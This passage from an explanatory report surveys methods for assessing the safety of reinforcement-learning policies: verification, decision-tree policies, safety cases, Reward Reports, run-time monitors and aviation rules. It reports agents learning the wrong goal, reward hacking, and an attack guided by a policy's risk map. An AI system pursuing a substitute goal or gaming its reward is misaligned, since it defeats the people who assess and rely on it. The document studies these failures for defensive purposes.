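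In 2026, they credited the field with substantial progress in extracting features, tracing calculations and changing behaviour in targeted ways. But they wrote that the methods' usefulness for AI safety "remains debated", and that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They cited other 2026 work in which automated auditors gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading activations.

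Researchers also disagree about what to aim for. Some want a complete account of how a network works, while others prefer partial methods that help with a particular task now, such as monitoring. Most of the techniques were developed on language models, and Barez and colleagues note that large studies of other network types, including the image-processing networks common in game-playing agents, are still scarce. Methods that trace a calculation in detail usually explain a single output. It is still hard to summarise behaviour over many steps, such as the weaving of the lane-keeping rule, where the problem is not in any single output.

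## Proving properties of a policy, and training policies that people can read

Inspection can miss a harmful mechanism, but a mathematical proof can rule out a specified behaviour for every input in a range. Researchers call the search for such proofs *formal verification*. Another approach is to represent the policy in a form people can read, usually a decision tree.

### Bounding what a network can do

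Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall, with x between 0 and 1, and a tiny network decides how far it moves towards the wall:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The robot therefore moves half a metre if it is at least that far from the wall, and otherwise moves up to the wall. Its new distance, x − a, is always between 0 and 0.5, so the property "x never falls below 0" holds, meaning that the robot never drives into the wall.

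The simplest way to check this automatically is *interval arithmetic*, in which a program calculates with ranges instead of single numbers:

1. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. The smallest possible a is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1.
4. The smallest possible x − a is 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

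The computed range always contains the true one, but here it also contains negative distances, so the program has failed to prove a true property after a single step. If it uses this result as the starting range for the next step, the slack grows:

| Steps | True range of x | Computed range of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 |
| 2 | exactly 0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 3 | exactly 0 | −5 to 4.5 |
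| 10 | exactly 0 | −516.5 to 512.5 |

The bound is loose because x appears three times in x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), and interval arithmetic allows it a different value each time. A distance of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

One remedy is to split the starting range and treat each piece separately. With ten equal pieces, the computed range after one step is −0.1 to 0.6, and with a hundred it is −0.01 to 0.51. Splitting alone never quite brings the lower end to 0 in this example, and it takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. The InnoCube network has 39 inputs, and cutting the range of each in half would give about 550 billion pieces.

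A better remedy is to keep the formula instead of only its range. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so the new distance, x − x + ReLU(x − 0.5), simplifies to ReLU(x − 0.5), which is never negative. This proves the property without splitting the range. In a real network, many ReLUs have inputs that could be positive or negative, so they do not simplify this way. Verification programs enclose each of these ReLUs between straight lines and split the range only where the enclosure is too loose.

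In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) found that such bounding methods consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties to check grew. An exact solver either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A bounding method can end without an answer if the range it computes is partly safe and partly unsafe.

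Some programs map the whole set of inputs on which a policy chooses an unsafe action. Developers can learn more from this map than from a single counterexample. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to produce the map. A method that relies partly on sampling covered 90.5 per cent of the unsafe set in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

### From one decision to a whole episode

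The most mature tools check one decision at a time. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the tool checks that no sensor reading within the expected noise gives "forward" the highest score. This check needs no model of the environment, but it cannot detect a problem like the weaving lane-keeping rule, where each move is sensible on its own.

*Reachability analysis* covers more than one step by computing a set that contains every state a controlled system could enter. Each step starts from the set computed for the previous one, so slack accumulates as it does in the table. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods often overestimated these sets badly. Better methods reduce the overestimation but do not eliminate it. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent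 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes computing even approximate sets as intractable for long episodes.

A proof can sometimes cover an endless episode without following it step by step. In the wall example, every x between 0 and 1 leads to a new x between 0 and 0.5. The same argument applies after every step, so a robot that starts between 0 and 1 never leaves that range. A set of states that the system cannot leave once inside is called an *invariant*. Control engineers use a related idea, the *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target.

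Finding a suitable set or function for a complicated policy is difficult. Developers can train a second network to supply one, but then they have to verify that network too.

### Turning reachable sets into a failure rate

Dong, Zhao and colleagues used reachability analysis to estimate how often an underwater robot would crash while docking in a cage (*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, 2022). For each starting position, they drew a box around the observed state to allow for sensor errors. They then computed a region for each later step that contained every position the robot could reach. If none of these regions touched the cage, the start was safe under their model of the robot and the water.

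They represented each region by a polynomial plus an error range, called a *Taylor model*, which keeps track of repeated variables much as the second remedy above does. The existing program POLAR approximated every ReLU by a polynomial. Dong and colleagues skipped the approximation whenever a ReLU's input was certain to be positive or certain to be negative, because the output then equals the input or zero, respectively. This reduced the mean computing time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds and gave tighter regions. With POLAR, errors built up so fast that almost every start looked unsafe.

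To get from single starts to an overall failure rate, they weighted each result by how often the robot would start there:

$$\hat p=\sum_i G(C_i)\,\big(1-P_i\big)$$

Here C_i is a small group of starting states, G(C_i) is the probability that an episode begins in it, and P_i is 1 if the program proved C_i safe and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues applied the method to 500 starting states. The estimate was more pessimistic than one from ordinary simulated runs, because a start counts as a failure whenever a computed region touches the cage, even if the robot would have missed it. They attribute the policy's poor reliability to training that rewarded fast docking but not safety.

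Each proof covers a box of states, whereas a simulated run covers only one. But the overall figure is a statistical estimate, because the 500 starts are a sample. Even if the program had proved all 500 safe, up to about 0.6 per cent of all starts could lack a proof, by the formula for a clean test record.

### How large a network these methods can handle

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the faster version of POLAR to a wheeled robot that drives around obstacles. The robot's state consists of 25 numbers, 20 of them distances from a laser scanner. The team limited the network's hidden layers to 26 units, less than half the width of InnoCube's layers, so that the program could analyse the network. The analysis still took 2.5 seconds for each state, or nearly four minutes for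 one trajectory, on ten processor threads.

This was also a weaker check than the one on the underwater robot. The program computed the range of actions the policy could take if its observations were slightly wrong. The team then simulated nine actions from that range for one control interval and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. They state that this does not prove a whole episode is safe.

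The resulting *safety rate*, the share of states that pass, is hard to interpret. One policy, trained without a safety constraint, collided in 15 per cent of episodes and had a safety rate of 98.4 per cent. Another, trained with a constraint, collided in only 4 per cent but had a lower safety rate, 97.4 per cent. When the team moved its best policy from simulation to a physical robot, collisions rose from 1.7 to 8 per cent of episodes while the safety rate stayed at about 99 per cent.

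He and colleagues take the stable safety rate as a sign that the policy keeps its margins on the real robot. It seems at least as likely that the rate does not measure whatever caused the extra collisions, because a robot can be safe for the next fraction of a second while driving into a gap it cannot get out of.

Tools that check single decisions can handle larger networks, but Marzari and colleagues still used small tasks in their comparison, such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. In July 2026 they wrote that verification over many steps had no standard benchmarks and that scale was its main bottleneck. Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because a program has to determine which memories the policy could actually have. Transformers add another problem because their calculations, unlike those of ReLU networks, are not made of straight-line pieces.

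### Running the policy on every reachable state

If an environment has few enough separate states, a program can run the policy on each of them instead of bounding what the policy might do. This is a form of *model checking*, in which a program examines every possible course of events in a formal model.

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, began with a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Their program looked up the policy's action in the starting state, added every state that could follow, and repeated this for each new state until it found no more. The model checker Storm then calculated the exact probability of a chosen outcome. The taxi was certain to complete its first job, which involved 12 states, and to complete two jobs, which involved 206 states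 because the second passenger's location and destination are random.

The size of the network matters little here, because the program runs it only once for each state. Gross and Spieker also checked a cleaning-robot policy with four hidden layers of 512 units, or about 800,000 weights. The number of states is what limits such a program, which could not list every state of a robot with 20 continuous distance readings.

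The researchers also used the taxi's verified states to study the network. They calculated how strongly each pair of neurons rose and fell together across these states, then ranked the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages. For the task of completing two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were choosing among four destinations at random.

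Storm recalculated the probability exactly, so the cut certainly had this effect. The ranking has less support, because correlations based on 12 states are fragile and removing almost any input might disrupt a network. A fairer test would also cut some low-ranked inputs and check whether the taxi still finishes its jobs.

### Two things a proof takes for granted

Every proof about an episode depends on a model of the environment. If InnoCube's builders had proved that their policy always settles the satellite, the proof would have applied to a simulated satellite that lacked the delay in the real wheels. Dong and colleagues list their method's need for complete information about the environment as a limitation.

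A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. A researcher could in principle prove that a CoinRun agent never touches a monster, and the proof would be correct even if the agent runs past the coin. To expose the wrong goal, the researcher would have to specify that the agent reaches the coin wherever it is, and anyone who thought of that property could also test it by moving the coin.

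Some properties are hard to write down. "Brake if a pedestrian is less than 5 metres away" is easy to state for a policy that receives the distance as a number, but not for one that receives camera images, because nobody can list the pixel values that represent a pedestrian. Researchers usually verify a narrower property instead, such as that small changes to one particular image do not change the action.

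### Copying a network into a decision tree

Proofs are much easier when the policy is a decision tree, because each path through the tree is a short list of conditions followed by an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that trains a network first and then copies it into a tree:

1. The trained network plays several episodes, and the program records each state and the network's action in it.
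2. The program fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays further episodes, and the program records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached. This matters because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided.
4. The program adds the new records to the old ones, fits another tree, and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

When fitting a tree, VIPER gives each state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action would cost there:

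$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate of the return if it takes action a first. In Pong, a table-tennis game, every action might be worth between 9.9 and 10 points when the ball is far away, which gives a weight of 0.1. If the ball is about to arrive and the wrong move would lose a point, the weight is 1, so the program uses that state ten times as often.

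On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that won every point, as the network did. An earlier method without these weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. However, the tree's input was seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, not the screen image.

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong works, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. They proved something stronger for a simplified game in which the player keeps a ball bouncing off a paddle. A tree with 31 nodes played this game perfectly in tests, but the verifier found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

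The researchers looked at the faulty part of the tree and added one question that led to a safer action. The verifier then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof used the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. Each check took less than five seconds.

This shows what testing can miss and what a readable policy can offer. The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. Their proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the tree instead of the network.

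Copying can also reduce performance. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network it copied scored 4,189, a loss of about 4 per cent. The tree had 9,757 nodes, so reading it once at five seconds per node would take more than 13 hours. Some of this size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

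Smaller copies of a policy network are easier to read but often perform worse. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a decision tree trained to copy a network performs badly whenever a tree is a poor approximation of that network. In that case, a reader also learns little about the network from the tree.

### Rudin's argument and trees trained directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* cites her to support the view that trees are more transparent and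 easier to verify than other models.

Following her advice in reinforcement learning is difficult because standard training changes each weight slightly and measures the effect. A small change to a tree's question, such as from "speed above 2.0" to "speed above 2.01", usually has no effect but occasionally changes the action completely. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called SYMPOL. Each question in the tree has a definite yes-or-no answer when the policy acts, but the training program calculates its adjustments as if the answer changed smoothly around the threshold. A neural network estimates future reward during training, but the finished policy does not need it.

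Marton and colleagues compared these trees with trees copied from networks by a simpler method related to VIPER, and with the networks themselves. The table shows mean returns over 25 test episodes, five from each of five training runs. Higher returns are better, even when they are negative.

| Task | Tree trained directly | Copied tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 476 | 500 |
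| Swinging up a two-part arm | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Driving out of a valley | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Holding a pendulum upright | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

Rudin's claim about accuracy holds up on about half of these tasks. On the lava task, the directly trained tree beat the network. But on the spacecraft task the tree did far worse, and a rule allowing only readable policies would have meant accepting that. An operator would have to decide whether being able to read the policy is worth the additional failed landings. London's objection to a blanket preference for simpler models is strongest in cases like this.

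The trees do worse on some physical tasks because each test in a tree uses only one input. The conventional controller on InnoCube combines the pointing error and the spin in one short formula. A tree that tests them separately can only approximate that formula in steps, which takes many tests. Marton and colleagues consider trees best suited to environments made up of distinct categories, such as grid squares that contain either lava or a wall.

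### Reading a wrong goal in a tree

The clearest example of the benefit of reading a policy comes from DistShift, a small grid world where the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner, and the directly trained tree solved this level consistently. When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they saw that it had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, but it had not learned to look for the goal.

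The team then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Policies that nobody could read also got stuck, but their training results did not reveal the problem. After the team retrained the tree on levels with random positions, the agent recognised the goal and walked to it.

Reading the tree revealed the fault before the test confirmed it. Evidence of this kind would weaken premise 1 of the argument about testing. Readers can also use a tree to establish that something is missing from a policy. If no question in the tree refers to the goal, the policy cannot respond to it. But this example is easy, because the grid is tiny, its designers built it to reveal this kind of failure, and the researchers knew what to look for.

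The trees were also small enough to read. After the program removed redundant branches, they averaged about 50 nodes, or roughly 25 rules. The deeper of the two kinds of copied tree in the study averaged 292 nodes, and the VIPER tree for HalfCheetah was more than thirty times that size.

When a policy plays from images, part of the system may remain opaque even if the policy is a small tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent work on video games assumes that another neural network has turned the screen into a list of objects. A person can read the rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle", but whether the policy follows the real ball depends on a network that nobody can read.

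## What a holistic assessment has to cover

A policy can be unsafe to use even when its reported failure rate, its proof and its readable decision tree are all correct. The failure rate applies only to the stated conditions, the proof applies only to the stated property, and the tree is only as reliable as its inputs.

A *holistic assessment* uses several kinds of evidence to judge a policy in the setting where it will be deployed. It has to cover every property that matters for safety and how those properties affect one another in that setting.

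### Why a weighted sum fails

The easiest way to combine several results is a weighted sum. Suppose a company gives a warehouse robot 1 point for each delivery in a day and subtracts 5 points for each collision with a person. Policy A makes 40 deliveries without a collision and scores 40. Policy B makes 50 deliveries, hits one person and scores 45, so the company picks B. A penalty of 20 points would put A ahead of B, but a third policy with 65 deliveries and one collision would then beat A by 45 to 40. However large the penalty, enough deliveries can offset a collision, so collisions stop affecting the verdict once the task score is high enough, even though the assessment includes them.

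In real tasks, reward and safety often conflict. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) distinguishes *reward faults*, such as arriving late, from *functional faults*, such as running a red light. A car that ignores a stop sign arrives sooner and may earn more reward.

A sum of separate scores also hides interactions. Suppose the robot brakes when a person is 1 metre away. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the grip of the floor and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ at 0.5 on a dry floor and 0.1 on a wet one, the distances are as follows:

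| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 metres per second | 0.4 m | 2.0 m |

If a robot hits people only when it is moving fast on a wet floor, testers who try low and high speeds on a dry floor but only low speed on a wet floor will see it stop in time in all three tests. They can't discover the failure by weighting those results differently.

A better rule checks the limits first and compares performance only among the policies that pass:

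$$F_k(\pi,c)\le \ell_k\qquad\text{for every hazard } k \text{ and every condition } c$$

Here F_k(π, c) is the probability that policy π causes hazard k under conditions c, such as a wet floor at high speed, and ℓ_k is the highest probability the assessor will accept. The formula does not include deliveries, so making more of them cannot compensate for exceeding a limit. Setting the limits still involves a trade-off, because testing cannot show that a robot will never collide, and someone has to decide what rate is low enough. But that person has to choose the limit openly, before seeing how many deliveries a looser one would allow.

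### Ten items and their questions

The earlier experiments suggest ten items that an assessment should cover:

| Item | Question |
|---|---|
| Competence | Does the policy do its task often enough? |
| Hard constraints | How often does it do something forbidden? |
| Worst episodes | How bad are its failures when they happen? |
| Changed conditions | Does it still work when its surroundings differ from training? |
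| Learned goal | What does it pursue when the intended goal and its substitutes come apart? |
| Hostile inputs | Can someone make it fail on purpose? |
| People and other agents | Can people supervise it, and how do they and other machines respond to it? |
| Slow effects | What does it change in its surroundings over months or years? |
| Changes after release | Who will notice if the policy or its use changes, and what will they do? |
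| Limits of the evidence | What did nobody test, and how far does the simulator differ from reality? |

The answer to one question in an assessment can depend on the answer to another. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that an attacker could make even a demonstrably safe robot collide with things by interfering with its sensors. Revealing how a policy behaves can also help an attacker. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) mapped an agent's behaviour and showed the estimated risk of each action. An attack guided by the map reduced the agent's safety by about 72 per cent at an attack rate of 50 per cent. They then used what they had learned to protect the agent with a separate safe policy and a *shield*, a program that blocks dangerous actions. Because such a map could help attackers as well as defenders, a developer should probably repair the policy before publishing one.

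An assessment also has to cover whether human supervision would work in practice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs training, useful alerts and a workable way to take over. A supervisor who has two seconds to understand an alarm may meet the written requirement without making anyone safer.

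Designers can also move a risk outside the system they are assessing. *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors cover only the road surface. Pedestrians then have to do more to avoid an accident, but the car might still do well on every test of how it handles the road.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

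A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Safety cases often show this structure as a tree in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation.

For the warehouse robot, the overall claim might be that it is safe on the day shift in one building. One smaller claim would be that it hits a person at most once in 10,000 trips, which an upper limit like the one CORE-RL calculates could support. A second would be that the test trips resemble real ones, with a survey of the building's floors and traffic as evidence. A third would be that staff can stop the robot within a second. Someone who reports only a failure rate assumes the second claim without stating it. If the claim is stated, a reviewer can question it, for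 example by asking what happens when the floor has just been mopped.

Safety cases are much older than DRL. Engineers can build them for machine learning with a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which was designed for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for policies, as AMLAS-RL.

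### AMLAS-RL on a delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues worked through an example with a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid one obstacle and spend little time in eight zones that could damage its cargo. Its network receives 48 distance readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The method has six stages, each of which should add a piece to the safety case:

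1. *Scope.* The team describes the system and its surroundings and sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in the unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. The limit of 20 steps came from a hazard study.
2. *Requirements for the policy.* The team translates these into requirements that the policy's developers can use. An image classifier might need a permitted error rate, but this policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements stay the same.
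3. *Data.* There is no fixed dataset to inspect, so the team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate group writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.
4. *Learning.* The developers choose the reward, train the network and run 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects.
5. *Verification.* The separate group runs 500 random trials and 250 in which the vehicle starts 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It also builds a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 trials and calculates the probability of each outcome with a model checker.
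6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log the sequence of events before any failure.

The policy passed its internal test and most of the verification:

| | Requirement | Internal test | Random trials | Starts near obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
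| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

When the vehicle started near the obstacle, it missed two of the three requirements, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. The example is most useful for showing that a policy that passed 1,000 ordinary trials can fail harder ones chosen by people who did not build it. Starting near the obstacle hardly affected the share of missions that reached the goal, but it increased the time spent in the unsafe zones by half, perhaps because the vehicle swerved into them.

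The evidence for the passes is weaker than it appears in the table. The second requirement sets a limit for each mission, but the teams checked only the average, so many missions could have exceeded the limit. A tail measure would have shown whether they did. A crash also ends a mission early, leaving less time to enter a zone, so more collisions could make the second result look better.

The first requirement has almost no margin. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent would have nearly a one-in-four chance of reaching the goal in at least 602 of 1,000 trials. In about 32 per cent of the internal trials, the vehicle neither reached the goal nor hit the obstacle, so it must have run out of energy. Successful missions used an average of only 89 of the 250 available units, which suggests that in many of the trials where the vehicle ran out, it got stuck rather than being a little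 too slow.

The paper also contains errors that a reviewer of a real safety case would have to catch. In the definitions for the model checker, state 2 means a collision and state 3 means reaching the goal, but the requirement formulas swap them. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for collisions. A rate of 7.56 per cent cannot come from 1,000 trials, since it would mean 75.6 collisions. The results look sensible, so these errors are probably in the text and not in the software. But other people have to rely on a safety case, and a mistake like the first could make a correct proof support the opposite of what they think it does.

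Imrie and colleagues did not run stage 6 because the policy had failed stage 5. They have worked only in simulation so far and plan to repeat the example with a physical robot. A second attempt would also need new hidden tests. Once developers know that the verifiers start the vehicle near the obstacle, they can train for that case, and passing it would be weaker evidence.

### SAFE-RL on drones

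*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety case can encourage its writers to collect only supporting evidence, because it begins with the claim that the system is safe. The paper's framework, SAFE-RL, uses questions instead of claims. Its 17 questions fall under three goals: readiness for the real world, management of risk, and human control. They include whether the training scenarios were varied enough and whether a person can take over. Developers have to support every answer by choosing from listed kinds of evidence or writing their own justification.

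Three specialists in reinforcement learning answered the questions for their own projects. The first project keeps small drones apart, the second plans routes that save the drones' batteries, and the third commands small ground vehicles. One question was whether the system can detect when the agent is under attack or in a situation outside its training. The developer of the first project planned to measure how far each observation lies from the training average, allowing for how much each quantity normally varies, and to raise an alert when readings cross fixed limits.

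The second developer admitted having no "complete answer" and described what would be possible if the drone already carried an anomaly detector. The published table marks this answer with both a question mark and a tick. When asked whether a human overseer would see the factors that matter most for safety, both drone developers described displays that the overseer will have in the future. The third developer said the question did not apply because only the people who train the vehicles oversee them.

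Answering the questions exposed a missing detector and a missing overseer in a form that another person can follow up, but the answers do not show that any of the systems is safe. Several of the answers are plans, and Dearstyne and colleagues report no flight results. All three specialists had helped to shape the questions. No one has yet tested whether outside assessors would give the same answers, or whether projects with better answers have fewer accidents.

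### Reward Reports for systems that change in use

Model cards (short, standard descriptions of a trained model) and AI developers' pre-release reports mostly describe a system at one moment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers keep revising for as long as the system is in use. The document's six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the reward, the people and organisations affected, the technical design, the evaluation, and maintenance.

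Some of the entries would help an assessor directly. Developers must list the measures they left out of the reward and explain why those still need watching. They must also describe known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and discuss how far their tests support conclusions about the system in use. The maintenance section sets dates for revising the report and *triggers* that require an earlier revision. For the warehouse robot, a trigger might be more than two collisions in 1,000 trips, or new shelving. A changelog records what the developers changed and why.

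The proposal rests on a distinction between three kinds of feedback, which Lambert and colleagues explain with a thermostat:

- *Control feedback* runs from what the system measures to what it does. The thermostat turns on the furnace when the house is cold.
- *Behaviour feedback* changes the policy. A smart thermostat looks at past temperatures and heats more aggressively in winter.
- *Exogenous feedback* runs through the world outside the design. People in the warmer house may change how they dress, and other appliances may use more electricity. Both can affect the temperature that the thermostat measures next.

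Freezing a policy stops behaviour feedback but not exogenous feedback. Gilbert and colleagues make this point about chatbots whose weights do not change during use, and it applies equally to a robot with a frozen policy. Warehouse staff may start to walk in front of a robot that always gives way. If they do, its old test results will no longer apply to the building it works in.

Gilbert and colleagues worked on one of their example reports with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve from its users' comments. The report raises practical questions, such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take it offline and who could veto its use. Gilbert and colleagues have not tested whether teams that keep such reports prevent more harm. A company can also fill in a changelog after harm has occurred,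 which helps the next assessor but not the people already affected.

### Monitors for what testing missed

A *run-time monitor* watches a policy in use and raises an alarm or takes over when it detects danger. InnoCube's cut-off module, which uses fixed limits, is a simple example. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, similarly places learned models inside a "safety cage".

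A fixed limit reacts only when something is already close to going wrong. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a monitor that tries to predict a violation earlier from the policy's *Q-values*, its estimates of the return from each available action. They ran a trained policy many times and labelled each episode safe or unsafe. They then divided every Q-value by a constant d, rounded the result up, and grouped together the states whose rounded values matched for all actions. With d = 0.5, estimates of 2.1 and 2.4 both become 5, while 2.6 becomes 6. A larger d gives coarser groups. A *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that vote, learned which groups tend to appear in unsafe episodes. In use, the monitor updates the probability of a violation at every step.

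Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated pole balancing, Mountain Car and motorway driving. It predicted violations about halfway through an episode, with few false alarms. That could leave time to brake or hand control to a person.

The monitor only works with policies that have a fixed list of actions and no random element, so it would not work on InnoCube's network, which outputs three continuous torques. Zolfagharian and colleagues call it a black-box method, but it needs the Q-values, which a vendor who returns only actions would not supply. Q-values also estimate reward, and the expected reward can be high even when a policy is doing something dangerous. Shefin and colleagues avoid this problem by training two separate estimators for a finished policy, one for its return and one for its risk. The risk estimator's errors stayed below 33.5 per cent, even under attack.

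A monitor trained on test episodes can catch more failures of the kinds that testing found, including cases too numerous to test one by one. It is much less likely to recognise a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. A better policy also produces fewer unsafe episodes for the monitor to learn from, which is why Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in the policy's training.

False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a policy fails in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and a monitor catches every failure but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of safe episodes. Operators would see about 100 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm makes a warehouse robot pause for a minute, but if it makes a car brake hard on a motorway, the monitor could cause more accidents than it prevents. An assessor therefore has to test the policy and its monitor together.

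### How far current rules reach

Aviation authorities are writing detailed rules for learned systems, but most of the documents so far leave out reinforcement learning. In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out the general principle that developers must demonstrate an AI system's safety before it is used in aviation. Engineers are waiting for a joint American and European standard to provide the details. A presentation of SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the standard's target publication date. According to The Air Current, an aviation industry publication, the first version will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning, which uses labelled examples.

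Other guidance has a similar scope. A NASA report on the evidence needed for learned aircraft components concentrates on static networks trained by supervised learning. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early uses rely on the most appropriate training methods, such as supervised learning, and then keep the model fixed within a defined operational design domain. The ECSS handbook covers supervised and unsupervised learning. InnoCube's policy was fixed before its first manoeuvre and had a safeguard around it, so it would meet two of these expectations, but it would still fall outside the handbook's scope because it was trained by reinforcement learning.

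Europe has started to close this gap. EASA's proposed specifications of November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present, and consultation on it closed on 12 August 2026. A concept paper is guidance that prepares for later rules, so it does not yet give developers a settled route to approval. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) had already proposed basing certification on how critical an application is and how independently it acts.

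The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies across industries and sets duties according to risk, not training method. It applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, a plan for new rules, describes the agency's task as responding to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. The Act therefore affects flight controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but the first detailed aviation specifications written in response to it do not cover them yet.

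Zolfagharian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the road vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 recommend monitoring during operation but do not explicitly address reinforcement learning agents. They argue that such agents should meet the standards anyway.

None of these documents bans reinforcement learning, but because they leave it out, developers and authorities have no agreed list of evidence, and each applicant has to negotiate one. Leaving it out may be sensible caution while the methods are immature, but it also means that the policies that are hardest to assess currently have the least guidance.

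### Cost, box-ticking and a single probability

A complete assessment would require a very large number of episodes. If each of ten conditions can be either normal or altered, there are 1,024 combinations. Running 299 episodes on each, enough to bound the failure rate at 1 per cent if none fail, would take about 306,000 episodes. This might be possible overnight in a simulator, but not on a physical robot. Testing only the 45 pairs of altered conditions would take about 13,500 episodes. This would catch a robot that fails when it moves fast on a wet floor, but would miss failures that need three changes at once.

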